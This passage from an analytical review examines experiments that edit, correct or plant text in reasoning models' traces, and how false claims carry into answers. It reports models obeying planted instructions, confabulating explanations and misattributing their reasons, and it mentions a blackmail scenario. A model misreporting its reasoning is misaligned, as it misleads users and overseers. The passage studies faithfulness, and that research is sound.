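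Their example of a Type I trace fits either account. R1 was asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced. It invented a title about email headers for RFC 3866, whose real title concerns language tags in a directory protocol. It then considered several candidates and quoted an invented web page as the top result of a search. It finally answered, falsely, that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

### Correcting the first false claim

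For the editing experiment, Lu and colleagues took 40 traces that had ended in hallucinated answers and used OpenAI's o3 model to identify the first false claim in each. They used only traces for which o3 picked the same sentence in five runs, and then checked the sentences by hand. They also used o3 to write the corrections in the style of a trace, with phrases such as "Hmm...".

In separate runs, they inserted each correction before the false claim, where it might steer the model away from the error; in place of the claim; or after the claim, so that the error stayed in the trace and the correction read like a second thought. Each time, they cut off the rest of the original trace and had a model write a new continuation and answer. They used R1-14B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, rather than R1 itself.

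R1-14B accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the edits reversed the hallucinated outcome. There appear to have been 120 edits, three for each of 40 traces, because these and 30 runs from a reverse experiment add up to the 150 cases that human reviewers annotated. On that count, 27 edits succeeded: 9 of 40 before the false claim, 12 of 40 at it and 6 of 40 after it. These numbers are too small to show which position works best. If the three edits to a trace tended to succeed or fail together, the 95% confidence interval for the 22.5% rate would run from about 12% to 38%.

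Reviewers marked a correction as accepted if it appeared word for word in the new trace or if the trace clearly incorporated it. This standard was loose because the experimenters had put the sentence there, so its presence is weak evidence that the model used it. The standard for recovery was strict, since reviewers marked a hallucination as persistent if the new answer contained any factual error. In one case, the correction led the model to discard a false claim, but the answer still counted as a failure because it contained another error. The 22.5% figure is therefore a minimum for how often the targeted error disappeared.

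A bigger problem is that Lu and colleagues describe no runs in which R1-14B continued the same 40 traces without a correction, so it's unclear how many answers would have been correct anyway. At least 90% of the answers changed at every edit point, but many of the new answers may just be different fabrications, especially since a different model wrote them.

### What a failed correction could mean

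Lu and colleagues call the result "chain disloyalty", meaning that a chain of reasoning stays on its flawed course despite correction. The 93 failures have several other possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about whether false claims cause false answers.

The answer may never have depended on the claim that the experimenters corrected. A hallucinated trace contained about seven false claims on average, and they corrected only the first. In the lighthouse example, a trace might begin by misdating the harbour and only later give 1862 for the lighthouse. Correcting the harbour's date would do little if the model was already likely to answer 1862. The selection rule makes such cases more likely, because Type I questions had to produce wrong and consistent answers in at least four of five runs, which suggests that R1 was already likely to give those answers.

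Missing knowledge could also produce a new error after the old one is corrected. Suppose an experimenter corrects the invented title of RFC 3866, but the model still doesn't know which document RFC 3866 replaced, so it invents an answer. The invented title may well have caused the first false answer, but the test would record a failure because the new answer is also false. Using R1-14B probably made this more common, since a smaller model tends to know fewer obscure facts.

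Alternatively, the model may give little weight to text it did not write, as in Macar and colleagues' blackmail test. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that the correction failed because it did not come from the model's own knowledge. In one of their cases, the model immediately dropped the correction and then made new false claims. The problem may be worse in their design than in most, because R1-14B had to continue from text written by R1 and a correction written by o3.

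The acceptance rate limits how many failures outright rejection can explain. R1-14B rejected roughly 34 of the 120 corrections. Even if every one of those runs failed, about 59 of the 93 failures came after the model had accepted the correction. This limit depends on the reviewers' loose standard for acceptance, which a model could meet by repeating a correction and then ignoring it.

A successful correction is ambiguous because it adds a true claim as well as removing the false one. If the experimenter changes "the county history gives 1862" to "the county history gives 1874", the model may copy 1874 into its answer. That would show that the model uses dates in its trace, but not that it would have said "I don't know" if the trace had contained no date. To test that, the experimenter could delete the sentence and prevent the model from writing another like it.

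### When the false premise is in the question

Type II questions deliberately put false facts in the prompt. The prompt is a common cause of false claims in the trace and the answer, because the model reads it when writing both. Correcting the trace leaves the false premise in the question. A model could reason correctly that checksums have nothing to do with forged HMACs and still write an answer explaining how they are related, because the user asked for that explanation.

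Some of the results are consistent with this explanation. The edited trace logically supported the answer in 80% of Type I cases but only 48.33% of Type II cases, which would match 48 of 60 runs and 29 of 60 runs. Some Type II answers therefore seem to have bypassed the trace, but the percentages don't show whether they followed the question's false premise or departed from the trace in some other way.

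Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for Type II. When Lu and colleagues gave the model separate statements from the same source pool and asked whether each was correct, it recognised 487 of 500 false ones and 478 of 500 true ones. They infer that the model goes along with the prompt even when it could recognise the error. Recognising a false statement is easier than noticing it inside a question that assumes it is true, but the result shows that the model had much of the relevant knowledge.

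This may also be why corrections worked better for Type II than for Type I, although the false premise remained in the prompt. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to lower confidence in Type II claims. Corrections may instead work better for Type II because they cue information the model already has, whereas it has little relevant information for Type I.

The strict rule for Type II also overstates how readily the model accepted false facts, because an answer that corrected two and missed the third still counted as hallucinated. Within the hallucinated traces, R1 adopted only 26% of the false facts from the question and corrected or rejected 74%. It introduced more errors from its own memory than came from the question, an average of 5.25 per trace, and adopted 56% of those.

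### Giving the model the whole solution

Maths problems can avoid some of this ambiguity, because the experimenter can supply everything needed for the right answer. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, 2025) inserted complete correct solutions into traces for problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition. They tested versions of LLaMA 70B and Qwen 7B trained to imitate R1, and DeepScaleR 1.5B, which was trained by reinforcement learning. All three models date from early 2025, so they are far weaker than current ones.

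They first had a model solve each problem normally, then split its trace into "thoughts" wherever it wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each thought, they cut the trace and added the correct reasoning and answer, as though the model had written them. The inserted text began with "Alternatively," or, if it came before the first thought, "Okay, so". They then let the model continue. The model had solved some of the problems on its first attempt, but not others.

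Models often kept reasoning for a long time after receiving the solution, and sometimes rejected it. In one case, DeepScaleR almost always ended with a wrong answer, even with the right one in its trace. None of the models confidently reached the right answer to the last problem of the second exam paper. In one trace, the model did eventually accept the correct answer, 315, but only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, and it gave the time available as a reason. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues saw the pattern they had hoped for only twice. In the case they illustrate, the model consistently accepted the solution and reasoned much less afterward when the solution came after at least 17 of the model's own thoughts.

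These cases show that a correct answer in the trace doesn't guarantee a correct final answer, but they don't show how often models reject a correct solution. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues mainly report how many tokens the models wrote after the solution, and don't give the overall share of runs that ended correctly. A model that checks the solution at length and then adopts it has still recovered. With LLaMA 70B, runs on four problems reached the correct answer within 2,000 tokens, while other problems took much longer even when the model eventually accepted the solution.

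Missing facts can't explain the rejections, but two of the other explanations remain possible. The solution came from outside, and its style may have differed from the model's own. The earlier wrong attempts also stayed in the trace and may have influenced the model more than the solution did. The word "Alternatively," may also have affected the result, because these models use it to introduce ideas that they often abandon. Beginning with "So the answer is clearly" might have produced a different result.

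This seems to conflict with *The Last Word Often Wins*, which found that models tend to copy the answer stated in a finished trace. The difference may be that Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues let their models keep reasoning. A model that has to answer immediately after a solution has little chance to question it.

### Adding errors to correct traces

Lu and colleagues also ran the editing experiment in reverse. They took 30 traces without hallucinated answers, chose an early point in each by hand, inserted a false claim they had written, and had R1-14B continue. The model accepted 16 of the 30 false claims (about 53%), and 6 of the 30 answers (20%) were hallucinated.

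In one of their examples, the inserted error led to further false claims and reached the answer. In another, the model accepted the error but dropped it a few steps later, and the trace and answer ended up much the same as before. In a third, the model rejected the error immediately and reached the correct answer by a rather different path.

Even the 20% may overstate the harm, because some of the six errors could be R1-14B's own mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) avoids this problem by planting errors in each model's own correct traces and having that same model continue them.

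### Why removing and planting claims can give different answers

Correcting false claims fixed 22.5% of hallucinated outcomes, and planting errors made 20% of correct outcomes wrong. These similar rates measure different things, because a correction tests whether the false answer needed the claim, while a planted error tests whether a false claim is enough to produce a false answer.

A claim can be enough to produce an answer without being necessary for it. In the earlier example of a trace with four recollections of 1862, no single recollection is necessary, but planting just one in a clean trace might produce 1862. A claim can also be necessary without being enough. Suppose a trace claims that the harbour opened in 1859 and that the lighthouse followed three years later. Removing either claim breaks the calculation that gives 1862, but planting only one may have no effect.

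The two tests also tend to use different questions. Researchers plant errors where the model was right and correct them where it was wrong. The following made-up figures show how much this can matter:

| How well the model knows the date | Wrong answers with the false claim | Wrong answers without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Partly | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
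| Not at all | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

A planting test that uses only the first row measures an effect of 10 points, and a removal test that uses only the last row measures 5 points. Both omit the middle row, where the false claim has the largest effect because the model can answer correctly without it but is misled when it appears in the trace.

Lu and colleagues' filters leave out many questions of this middle kind. The researchers kept only questions that R1 got wrong in at least four of five attempts or right in all five. Of the 863 Type II questions they generated, 287 fell into neither group, many of them presumably because the five answers were mixed. Gekhman and colleagues kept such questions when they compared traces for the same question, but they didn't edit any claims in those traces. Neither study therefore tests corrections where they seem most likely to change the answer.

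## Planting false statements in a model's own trace

Two experiments from early 2026 planted text in models' traces on a larger scale than Lu and colleagues did, with opposite results. In one, models nearly always solved maths problems correctly despite an invented fact planted partway through their reasoning. In the other, a short planted remark made models omit a name, such as Albert Einstein, from lists where it had almost always appeared.

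### Invented facts in solved maths problems

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the first experiment, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* They started from correct traces by nine open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. All nine models had solved every question in the set, which had 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The researchers cut each trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, changed it, and had the same model write eight new continuations.

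They changed the trace in seven ways. Two kept the reasoning sound, by adding a correct step or paraphrasing everything up to the cut. Two added noise, either random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. The other three were meant to mislead, by adding a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a reasoning trace on another subject. A separate model without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote everything except the noise.

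One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The answer is 64, because 564 is 12 less than 9 × 64, or 576. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation given in the problem.

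The paper's appendix lists a score for each model and cut point. The scores appear to be the share of continuations that ended correctly, since many of them aren't multiples of 1/600. Averaging them over the five cut points gives these results for maths:

| Change to the trace | Average of nine models | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 97.2% | 90.7% |
| Invented fact | 97.1% | 88.5% |
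| Wrong step | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Random characters | 95.1% | 86.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.9% | 86.4% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 91.7% | 77.9% |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | 90.6% | 67.6% |

The correct step is a good control for the invented fact because the same outside model wrote both. They differ mainly in whether the statement is true, and that made almost no difference to the answers. The exception was the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which did about 2 points worse after an invented fact than after a correct step, and about 3 points worse after a wrong step than after a correct one. These gaps are small but appeared at all five cut points.

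Von Recum and colleagues report that early changes did more harm, but early cuts also lowered scores in the control, where nothing false was planted. After an invented fact, the average score was 96.1% at the first cut and 98.1% at the last. After a correct step, it was 96.0% and 98.5%. Early cuts probably lower scores because they discard more of a trace known to be correct, which leaves the model more work to redo.

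They also report that larger models recovered better. For invented facts, this trend comes largely from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The other eight scored between 93.9% and 99.6%, and the lowest-scoring of them had 14 billion parameters. Large models did have trouble with irrelevant text. EXAONE-Deep-32B was right only 48.7% of the time when the opening of an unrelated trace was inserted at the first cut, and QwQ-32B averaged 81.0% after a Wikipedia paragraph.

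This may help explain why *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) came to a different conclusion about ability. It tested 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that those with better benchmark scores were often more fragile when distracted. A model that can reject a false equation may still be unable to get back to its task.

Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In the paper's example of a wrong step for the two-digit problem, the new number is 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is exactly how the problem defines it. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check a sample of the paraphrases, but they describe no similar check of the wrong steps or invented facts. If many of these were true, models had fewer errors to recover from than the labels indicate.

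A single error is also a milder test than the roughly seven false claims in each of Lu and colleagues' hallucinated traces. Von Recum and colleagues ran a further test on the logic problems, inserting up to five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed above 98%.

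### What "wait" does

Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". They had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or a misleading insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that reached the right answer.

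This doesn't establish that doubt caused the recovery. The classifier counted a sentence as doubtful if it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. "Wait, no, that's not quite right" counts as doubt by that standard, but it is also the correction itself, and a model that had already identified the error by any means would produce such a sentence.

Paraphrasing provides some causal evidence. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of later sentences. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 81.3% after a paraphrase at the first cut, compared with 99.0% after a correct step. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 maths paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so lost content is unlikely to account for the whole drop. But early paraphrases also shortened most models' traces by around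 60%, so the models may have done worse because they expressed less doubt or because they stopped working sooner.

On the logic problems, the researchers also added "Wait" straight after each change. At the first cut, the share of problems on which most continuations were right rose by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, but by only 1 point after an invented fact. Models usually recovered from an invented fact without help, which left little room for improvement. It would be more informative to prevent a model from writing phrases like "Wait" after an invented fact and check whether the error then reached the answer.

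Doubting a planted statement also helps only if the model has something to check it against. The model could check the planted fact against the two-digit problem, but the lighthouse question offers nothing to check 1862 against. The hallucinated traces in Lu and colleagues' study contained more re-examination than the correct ones, and their answers were still wrong.

The tendency to recover may itself be a trace habit. Five of the nine models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so their results are not independent evidence about reasoning models in general. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* reports controlled training comparisons in which students that imitated a teacher model inherited its poor recovery, even though the traces they learned from reached correct answers.

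### A planted reason to leave Einstein out

In the second experiment, from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues gave models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They chose requests whose answers nearly always included one item, such as Einstein. They then inserted a remark in the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and let it continue reasoning and answer.

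Each remark included a reason. In the plausible version, the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In the extreme version, it should avoid him because he was human and the model hated humans. Hao and colleagues collected 100 answers for each combination of request, model and condition, and counted how often the expected item appeared.

| Model | No planted remark | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
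|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. For Qwen3-8B with a plausible reason, the table implies an average drop of 86 points, but a separate analysis of 46 of the requests gives a median drop of 58. The two figures can't both be right, because with that median, the average over all 50 requests could be at most about 81. Either figure would be a large drop, and all three models showed large drops.

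Such an effect doesn't show that a false belief can change an answer, because each remark combined a reason with an order. The extreme reason applies to every other scientist the model could have named, so a model that acted on it would have listed nobody. A model that followed the order would be expected to leave out only Einstein.

A smaller test supports this reading. Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put the same instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the trace. The model left Lincoln out each time. It attributed the instruction to the user when it came in the user's message, but called the omission "my own decision" when the instruction came in the trace.

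A list without Einstein is odd but not false, so the main experiment didn't measure fabrication. Fabrications did appear when the researchers asked why the item was missing. The models acknowledged the extreme reason in only 1% to 18% of replies, depending on the model, and the plausible reason in 14% to 71%. These rates are minimums, because a reply counted only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. When the models didn't acknowledge the planted reason, they often invented an explanation, for example that they had favoured scientists whose work fell mainly within the twentieth century. These explanations weren't in the planted remark, so they don't show a false claim passing from the trace to the answer.

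### Why one kind of text was rejected and the other obeyed

A model can detect a false statement about a maths problem by checking it against the problem. Even if it misses the error, it may never use the invented fact, because it can solve the problem another way. An order to omit Einstein from a list, however, doesn't contradict the request. There is no correct list to compare with, so if the model obeys, further reasoning wouldn't reveal a mistake.

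The choice of questions also explains part of the difference. Both teams chose questions whose outcome was close to certain before they changed the trace. In maths, the outcome was close to certain because the model could work out the answer, and it still could after reading a false step. For the lists, the certainty came from a strong preference, which an instruction can override.

The selection of problems mainly limits what the maths result can show about fabrication. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so they could be fairly confident that new errors came from their changes. But like Lu and colleagues' filters, this mostly left out questions a model gets right only some of the time, where a false statement is most likely to matter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) states in its subtitle that task difficulty shapes the causal role of the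 trace. Under one of its methods, confidence injection, errors spread in 36.8% of cases, a much higher rate than the maths scores above would suggest.

Hao and colleagues also had no condition with neutral planted text. The baseline models wrote their traces uninterrupted, so part of the drop could have come from the interruption itself. The noise conditions in the maths experiment give a rough idea of how large that part might be. A Wikipedia paragraph lowered scores by about 6 points on average compared with a correct step, and by 18 points for the most affected large model, QwQ-32B. The planted orders lowered how often the expected item appeared by 56 to 93 points, so a neutral sentence would probably have left Einstein on most lists.

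Other comparisons would reveal more about why he disappeared:

| Planted in the trace | What Einstein's absence would show |
|---|---|
| "The list should cover several fields." | An ordinary remark can displace him |
| "I should avoid Einstein." | An order is enough without a reason |
| "Pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name." | A reason is enough without an order |
| "Einstein published nothing after 1899." | A false fact can change the answer |

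Only the last row tests a false fact that bears on the answer, since a scientist who published nothing after 1899 would hardly belong on the list. Models know Einstein's career well and would probably reject the sentence. The lighthouse case is harder because a model would have no knowledge that contradicts a planted recollection of the county history. Neither experiment included a case like that.

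### Flawed arguments in seven kinds of task

A third design allows a comparison between checkable and arguable questions. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a complete flawed argument in the trace before the model had written anything. OpenAI's o3 wrote each argument to lead to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened the arguments, and human reviewers checked a sample. The researchers ran 12 open models on the final set of 7,186 questions, which covered seven kinds of task, from computer code to legal decisions.

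They included only cases in which the planted argument opposed what the model had concluded without it. They counted a result as faithful only if the model's reasoning agreed with its answer both with and without the planted argument, or the model explained any change of position. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer. On this measure, 49.7% of results were unfaithful.

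That figure is easy to misread because it measures causal faithfulness in a particular sense. Suppose a model spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer. The definition counts this as unfaithful because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed, even though a user would be glad of it. A faithful result usually means that the model adopted the flawed argument and gave the wrong answer it led to.

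Read this way, the scores by task fit the contrast between the maths problems and the lists. Models had faithful results in 24% of included cases for code, 28% for maths and 70% for legal decisions, with the other four kinds of task between 52% and 58%. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error in maths or code to finish the task, while a legal question allows several defensible lines of argument. In maths and code, the models often made these repairs by moving from the flawed argument to another answer without mentioning the flaw.

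Adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples lowered the faithful share in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, from 60% to 46% for MiMo and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3. The researchers interpret this as a loss of faithfulness. It could also mean that the models became better at escaping a bad argument, since successful escapes lower the score. Separate figures for explained corrections, silent corrections and adopted errors before and after reinforcement learning would help settle this.

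Like the list experiment, *RFEval* has no neutral planted text. Its planted arguments also point to a complete answer, which a model could adopt without relying on any particular false claim in the argument. The results show that models follow bad arguments more readily where they can't easily check the outcome, but they don't show what effect a single invented recollection would have.

### Text the model would not have written

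All three experiments used text written by a person or another model. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. A language model has no separate record of which words it wrote, so a planted sentence has the same effect as an identical sentence the model wrote itself after the same text. The problem arises when the model was very unlikely to write the planted sentence there.

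Even true text seems able to prompt a check if its style makes it unlikely to the model. In the two-digit problem, the correct step from the outside model also made the reasoning model write "Wait" before it worked out that the step was right. Across the experiment, though, doubt rose least after harmless changes. A model's own false claims come in its usual style, so it may check them less, and the maths result could therefore understate the harm they do.

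The model's internal activity also reflects the difference in style. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity to distinguish altered from unaltered traces, and accuracy reached 99.6% for paraphrased traces. This doesn't show that the model uses the information to decide what to trust.

Text from another model does not always disrupt reasoning. In another test, the same researchers switched models 30% of the way through the trace, after making their change. QwQ-32B got most continuations right on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 99.3% when it continued its own trace. The smaller model did so on 67.1% of problems when continuing QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% when continuing its own. Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the trace.

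An edit can also change the next few lines without changing the outcome. In their blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues compared the text just before and after each inserted sentence. The model's immediate plan shifted in 65% of cases after handwritten sentences and in 67% after sentences the model had produced in context. Yet only the model's own sentences had large effects on whether it went on to blackmail. The researchers found that models often ignored sentences they hadn't produced or soon overrode them. A planted falsehood may likewise change the next few lines but be overridden before the model answers, so experimenters need to measure the answer itself.

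A model also tends to write a false claim where the question and the trace so far make that claim likely. If an experimenter plants "I recall that the county history gives 1862" in a trace that would probably have ended in 1874, the test creates a situation that would seldom arise naturally. It can show whether the sentence itself affects the final answer, but it will probably underestimate how often the answer follows the sentence in traces where the model tends to write it.

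Resampling can avoid this problem. An experimenter could stop the lighthouse trace at one point and have the model write the next sentence many times. In some versions the model would mention the county history and 1862, and in others it would state that no source comes to mind. The experimenter would then let the model finish from each version and compare the shares of fabricated answers. Because the text before that sentence is identical, the two groups can't differ in what the model was inclined to answer beforehand. Comparisons of whole traces, such as those in "Thinking to Recall", lack this advantage. Macar and colleagues used resampling to study decisions about blackmail, and it would suit invented facts equally well if the model writes the false sentence often enough to sample.

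### A false belief that shapes both trace and answer

Planting text does not rule out that something earlier produces both the false trace and the false answer. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, created such a common cause artificially. Ou altered a model's internal activity while it read a request, rather than adding words, so that the model took the request to be about something else.

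In one case, the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone, but the altered model reasoned that it needed to write one about a quark, and then did so. Across four models, the answer was about the false topic in 95 of 96 runs. When Ou asked six models to quote the request, they gave the false topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. The effect was specific to the topic Ou introduced, since altering the model with a different topic did not produce it.

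The altered state produced both the false statement about the request in these traces and the answer that repeated it. The trace elaborated on that state, but tracking would wrongly record a false claim carried from the trace to the answer. When a warning in the prompt named the true topic, the model explained the conflict in some traces by inventing a story that the user had made a mistake or asked for a correction. With each warning, at most 4% of runs produced a haiku about only the true topic.

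A true statement in the model's own output did not solve the problem either. In 90 of the warned runs, the model mentioned the true topic when it restated the request, but in 83 of those the haiku still didn't follow that topic. Similarly, when corrections of false claims failed, the model often accepted a true sentence and still gave a false answer. But when Ou put the false request into the prompt as ordinary text, a warning did correct it. Visible text was easier to override than the altered internal state, which is another reason to expect experiments with planted text to understate the influence of beliefs a model already holds.

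The experiment shows that a common cause can produce this pattern, but it doesn't measure how often one does so in ordinary use. Ou deliberately introduced a false belief about what the user had asked, rather than about the world. Ou mentions a companion experiment in which the method also transferred a recallable fact, so the effect isn't limited to misread requests. But a model that never learned a date may behave quite differently from one with a strong false belief.

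The results also don't show that the trace was irrelevant. Ou describes reasoning as an amplifier that develops a small initial change over hundreds of words. The altered internal state might have shaped the haiku directly, or mostly through a trace full of quarks. To find out, an experimenter could give the altered model a trace about cellphones and give an unaltered model the trace about quarks. These are the F(1, 0) and F(0, 1) comparisons described earlier, except that the model's internal state is altered instead of its training.

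## Reducing invention while a model reasons about images

Image descriptions let researchers study false claims that a model makes by itself rather than claims that someone planted. Researchers can check both the trace and the answer against the same list of objects in the picture and count the invented ones. The text-based audit in "Thinking to Recall" could not follow a claim from trace to answer like this, because it deleted statements that gave away the answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) compared inventions in the trace and the answer. They then changed how three small models choose words while reasoning, and the share of descriptions containing an invented object fell by about a third.

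### Counting invented objects

Their main measure, CHAIR, compares the objects that a description mentions with those that people have marked in the image. It has two versions, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, define as follows:

- CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_S = descriptions with at least one invented object / all descriptions

Suppose a photo shows a table set for dinner, without a knife. If a model's description names ten objects and only the knife is invented, its CHAIR_I is 10%, and it counts as one failure towards CHAIR_S. Neither version of CHAIR detects a wrong colour or position.

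Ma and colleagues asked R1-Onevision-7B to describe images in detail, separated each trace from its answer, and calculated an invention rate for both. Across outputs, the correlation between the two rates was above 0.96. They also report an R² above 0.92, but this is the correlation squared, so it isn't further evidence.

### How the image could produce the correlation

A cluttered or blurred image, like a hard question in the text-based audit, could lead to errors at both stages. But general difficulty would probably not produce a correlation as high as 0.96. Suppose the trace and the answer each name ten objects, every object named for a given image has the same probability of being invented, and this probability varies evenly from 0% to 20% across images. The correlation would then be only about 0.28, because which descriptions contain an invention would be largely random.

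A specific misreading of the image could produce a much higher figure. If a napkin looks like a knife, or the model strongly associates plates with knives, the same nonexistent knife may appear in both the trace and the answer. Copying from trace to answer would produce the same pattern. So would a real knife missing from the annotations, because it would count as an invention at both stages.

Gekhman and colleagues controlled for the question by comparing traces of the same question. Comparing several descriptions of the same photo would likewise control for the photo. Ma and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, but they don't report comparing descriptions of the same photo.

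Fang and colleagues sorted outputs by whether the trace contained an invention. Most answers that followed a trace with an invention also contained one, while answers that followed a trace without one almost never did. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The pattern suggests that inventions on this task rarely first appear in the answer. Fang and colleagues call their comparison a causal analysis, but they only sorted existing outputs.

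### Associative passages

Ma and colleagues also looked at where in the trace inventions occurred. They separated passages that stayed close to the image from passages that moved by association to related ideas, which they call divergent thinking. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three annotators checked them. The invention rate was about five times as high in the divergent passages as in the others.

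This could be partly circular. A sentence about a knife that isn't in the photo looks associative because the knife isn't there, and Ma and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the annotators from noticing inventions while they labelled. The comparison also can't establish their claim that divergent thinking is a "unique cause" of hallucination in reasoning models, because it only locates inventions within reasoning traces and includes no model that answers without one.

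### Adjusting the choice of words

The intervention uses a score called visual entropy, which is meant to detect words that the image doesn't clearly support. It works in four steps:

1. The model processes the image as a set of patches. For each patch, the researchers convert the model's internal state into probabilities over its vocabulary, as if the patch were about to produce a word.
2. When the model is about to write a word, they look up that word's probability at every patch. The score is low if the support is concentrated in a few patches and high if it is spread thinly over many.
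3. If the score is 0.5 or less, the model writes the word as usual.
4. If the score is above 0.5, they multiply the probability of every candidate word by e^(−0.75 × its own score), and the model chooses again.

For example, suppose "knife" has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.9, while "plate" has a probability of 0.3 and a score of 0.1. The adjustment reduces "knife" to about 0.25 and "plate" to about 0.28, so a model that always picks the most likely word writes "plate" instead of "knife".

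Ma and colleagues state that the score runs from 0 to 1, but this is guaranteed only if a word's probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1 across the patches, and the published formula omits that step. Without the rescaling, a word that no patch supports would score close to 0 and would not be adjusted.

The table gives CHAIR_S for the unmodified models, for FlexAC, which was the strongest of the four existing methods that Ma and colleagues tested, and for their own method:

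| Model | Unmodified | FlexAC | Visual entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT-3B | 23.8% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| PixelReasoner-7B | 22.0% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| R1-Onevision-7B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 15.8% |

The share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, for example from 9.4% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision-7B, so the improvement doesn't come just from naming fewer objects. The gain was smaller when PixelReasoner-7B sampled its words partly at random, with CHAIR_S falling from 25.8% to 21.5%.

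### Whether the adjustment stops when the answer begins

Applying the adjustment only to the trace would test whether fabrication in the trace carries over into the answer. The unmodified model would write the answer, and only the trace before it would differ. The test would also avoid a weakness of planted text, because the altered trace would contain only words that were already likely under the model.

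Ma and colleagues describe the method as changing the reasoning process, and they compare adjusting all of the thinking with adjusting only parts of it. But their published algorithm doesn't check whether the trace has ended. If the adjustment continues into the answer, it could remove the knife there directly, regardless of what the trace contained.

Ma and colleagues also don't specify whether the CHAIR scores in the table cover the answer or the whole output, although they scored traces and answers separately in their correlation study. In the outputs that Kong and colleagues examined, traces contained more inventions than answers did, and the whole-output score was closer to the trace score. A large drop in the whole-output score could therefore come mostly from fewer inventions in the traces.

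POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?", gives better evidence about answers because it grades only the reply. On its hardest version, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image, the method raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for all three models. Accuracy alone can't distinguish inventing fewer objects from missing fewer real ones, but POPE also reports an F1 score, which combines how many "yes" answers are right with how many real objects the model finds. The questions are split equally between present and absent objects, so the two scores together determine the errors. If a is accuracy and F is the F1 score:

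- share of real objects the model finds = F(1 − a) / (1 − F)
- share of absent objects it reports as present = the share above + 1 − 2a

By this calculation, R1-Onevision-7B reported about 12% of absent objects as present before the change and 4% after it. For PixelReasoner-7B, the rate fell from about 15% to 9%. GRIT-3B stayed at about 2%, and its accuracy rose because it missed fewer real objects. The method therefore seems to reduce inventions in two models' answers, but it could do so by changing the trace, by changing the answer directly, or both.

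Ma and colleagues also varied where PixelReasoner-7B received the adjustment:

| Where the adjustment applied | CHAIR_S | Accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| All thinking | 16.1% | 61.4% |
| Normal thinking only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Divergent thinking only | 15.4% | 64.0% |

The adjustment was bound to be weak in normal passages, because the method counts a passage as normal when its words have low scores, and it reduces the probability of low-scoring words only slightly. The normal-only result may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks that divergent passages cause the inventions.

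Two further runs would settle the question, one with the adjustment only in the trace and one with it only in the answer, as in the F(0, 1) and F(1, 0) comparisons. Until someone reports them, the experiment measures only the adjustment's total effect. Even a clear effect through the trace could not be attributed to the reduction in inventions alone, because the adjustment also changes true and harmless words.

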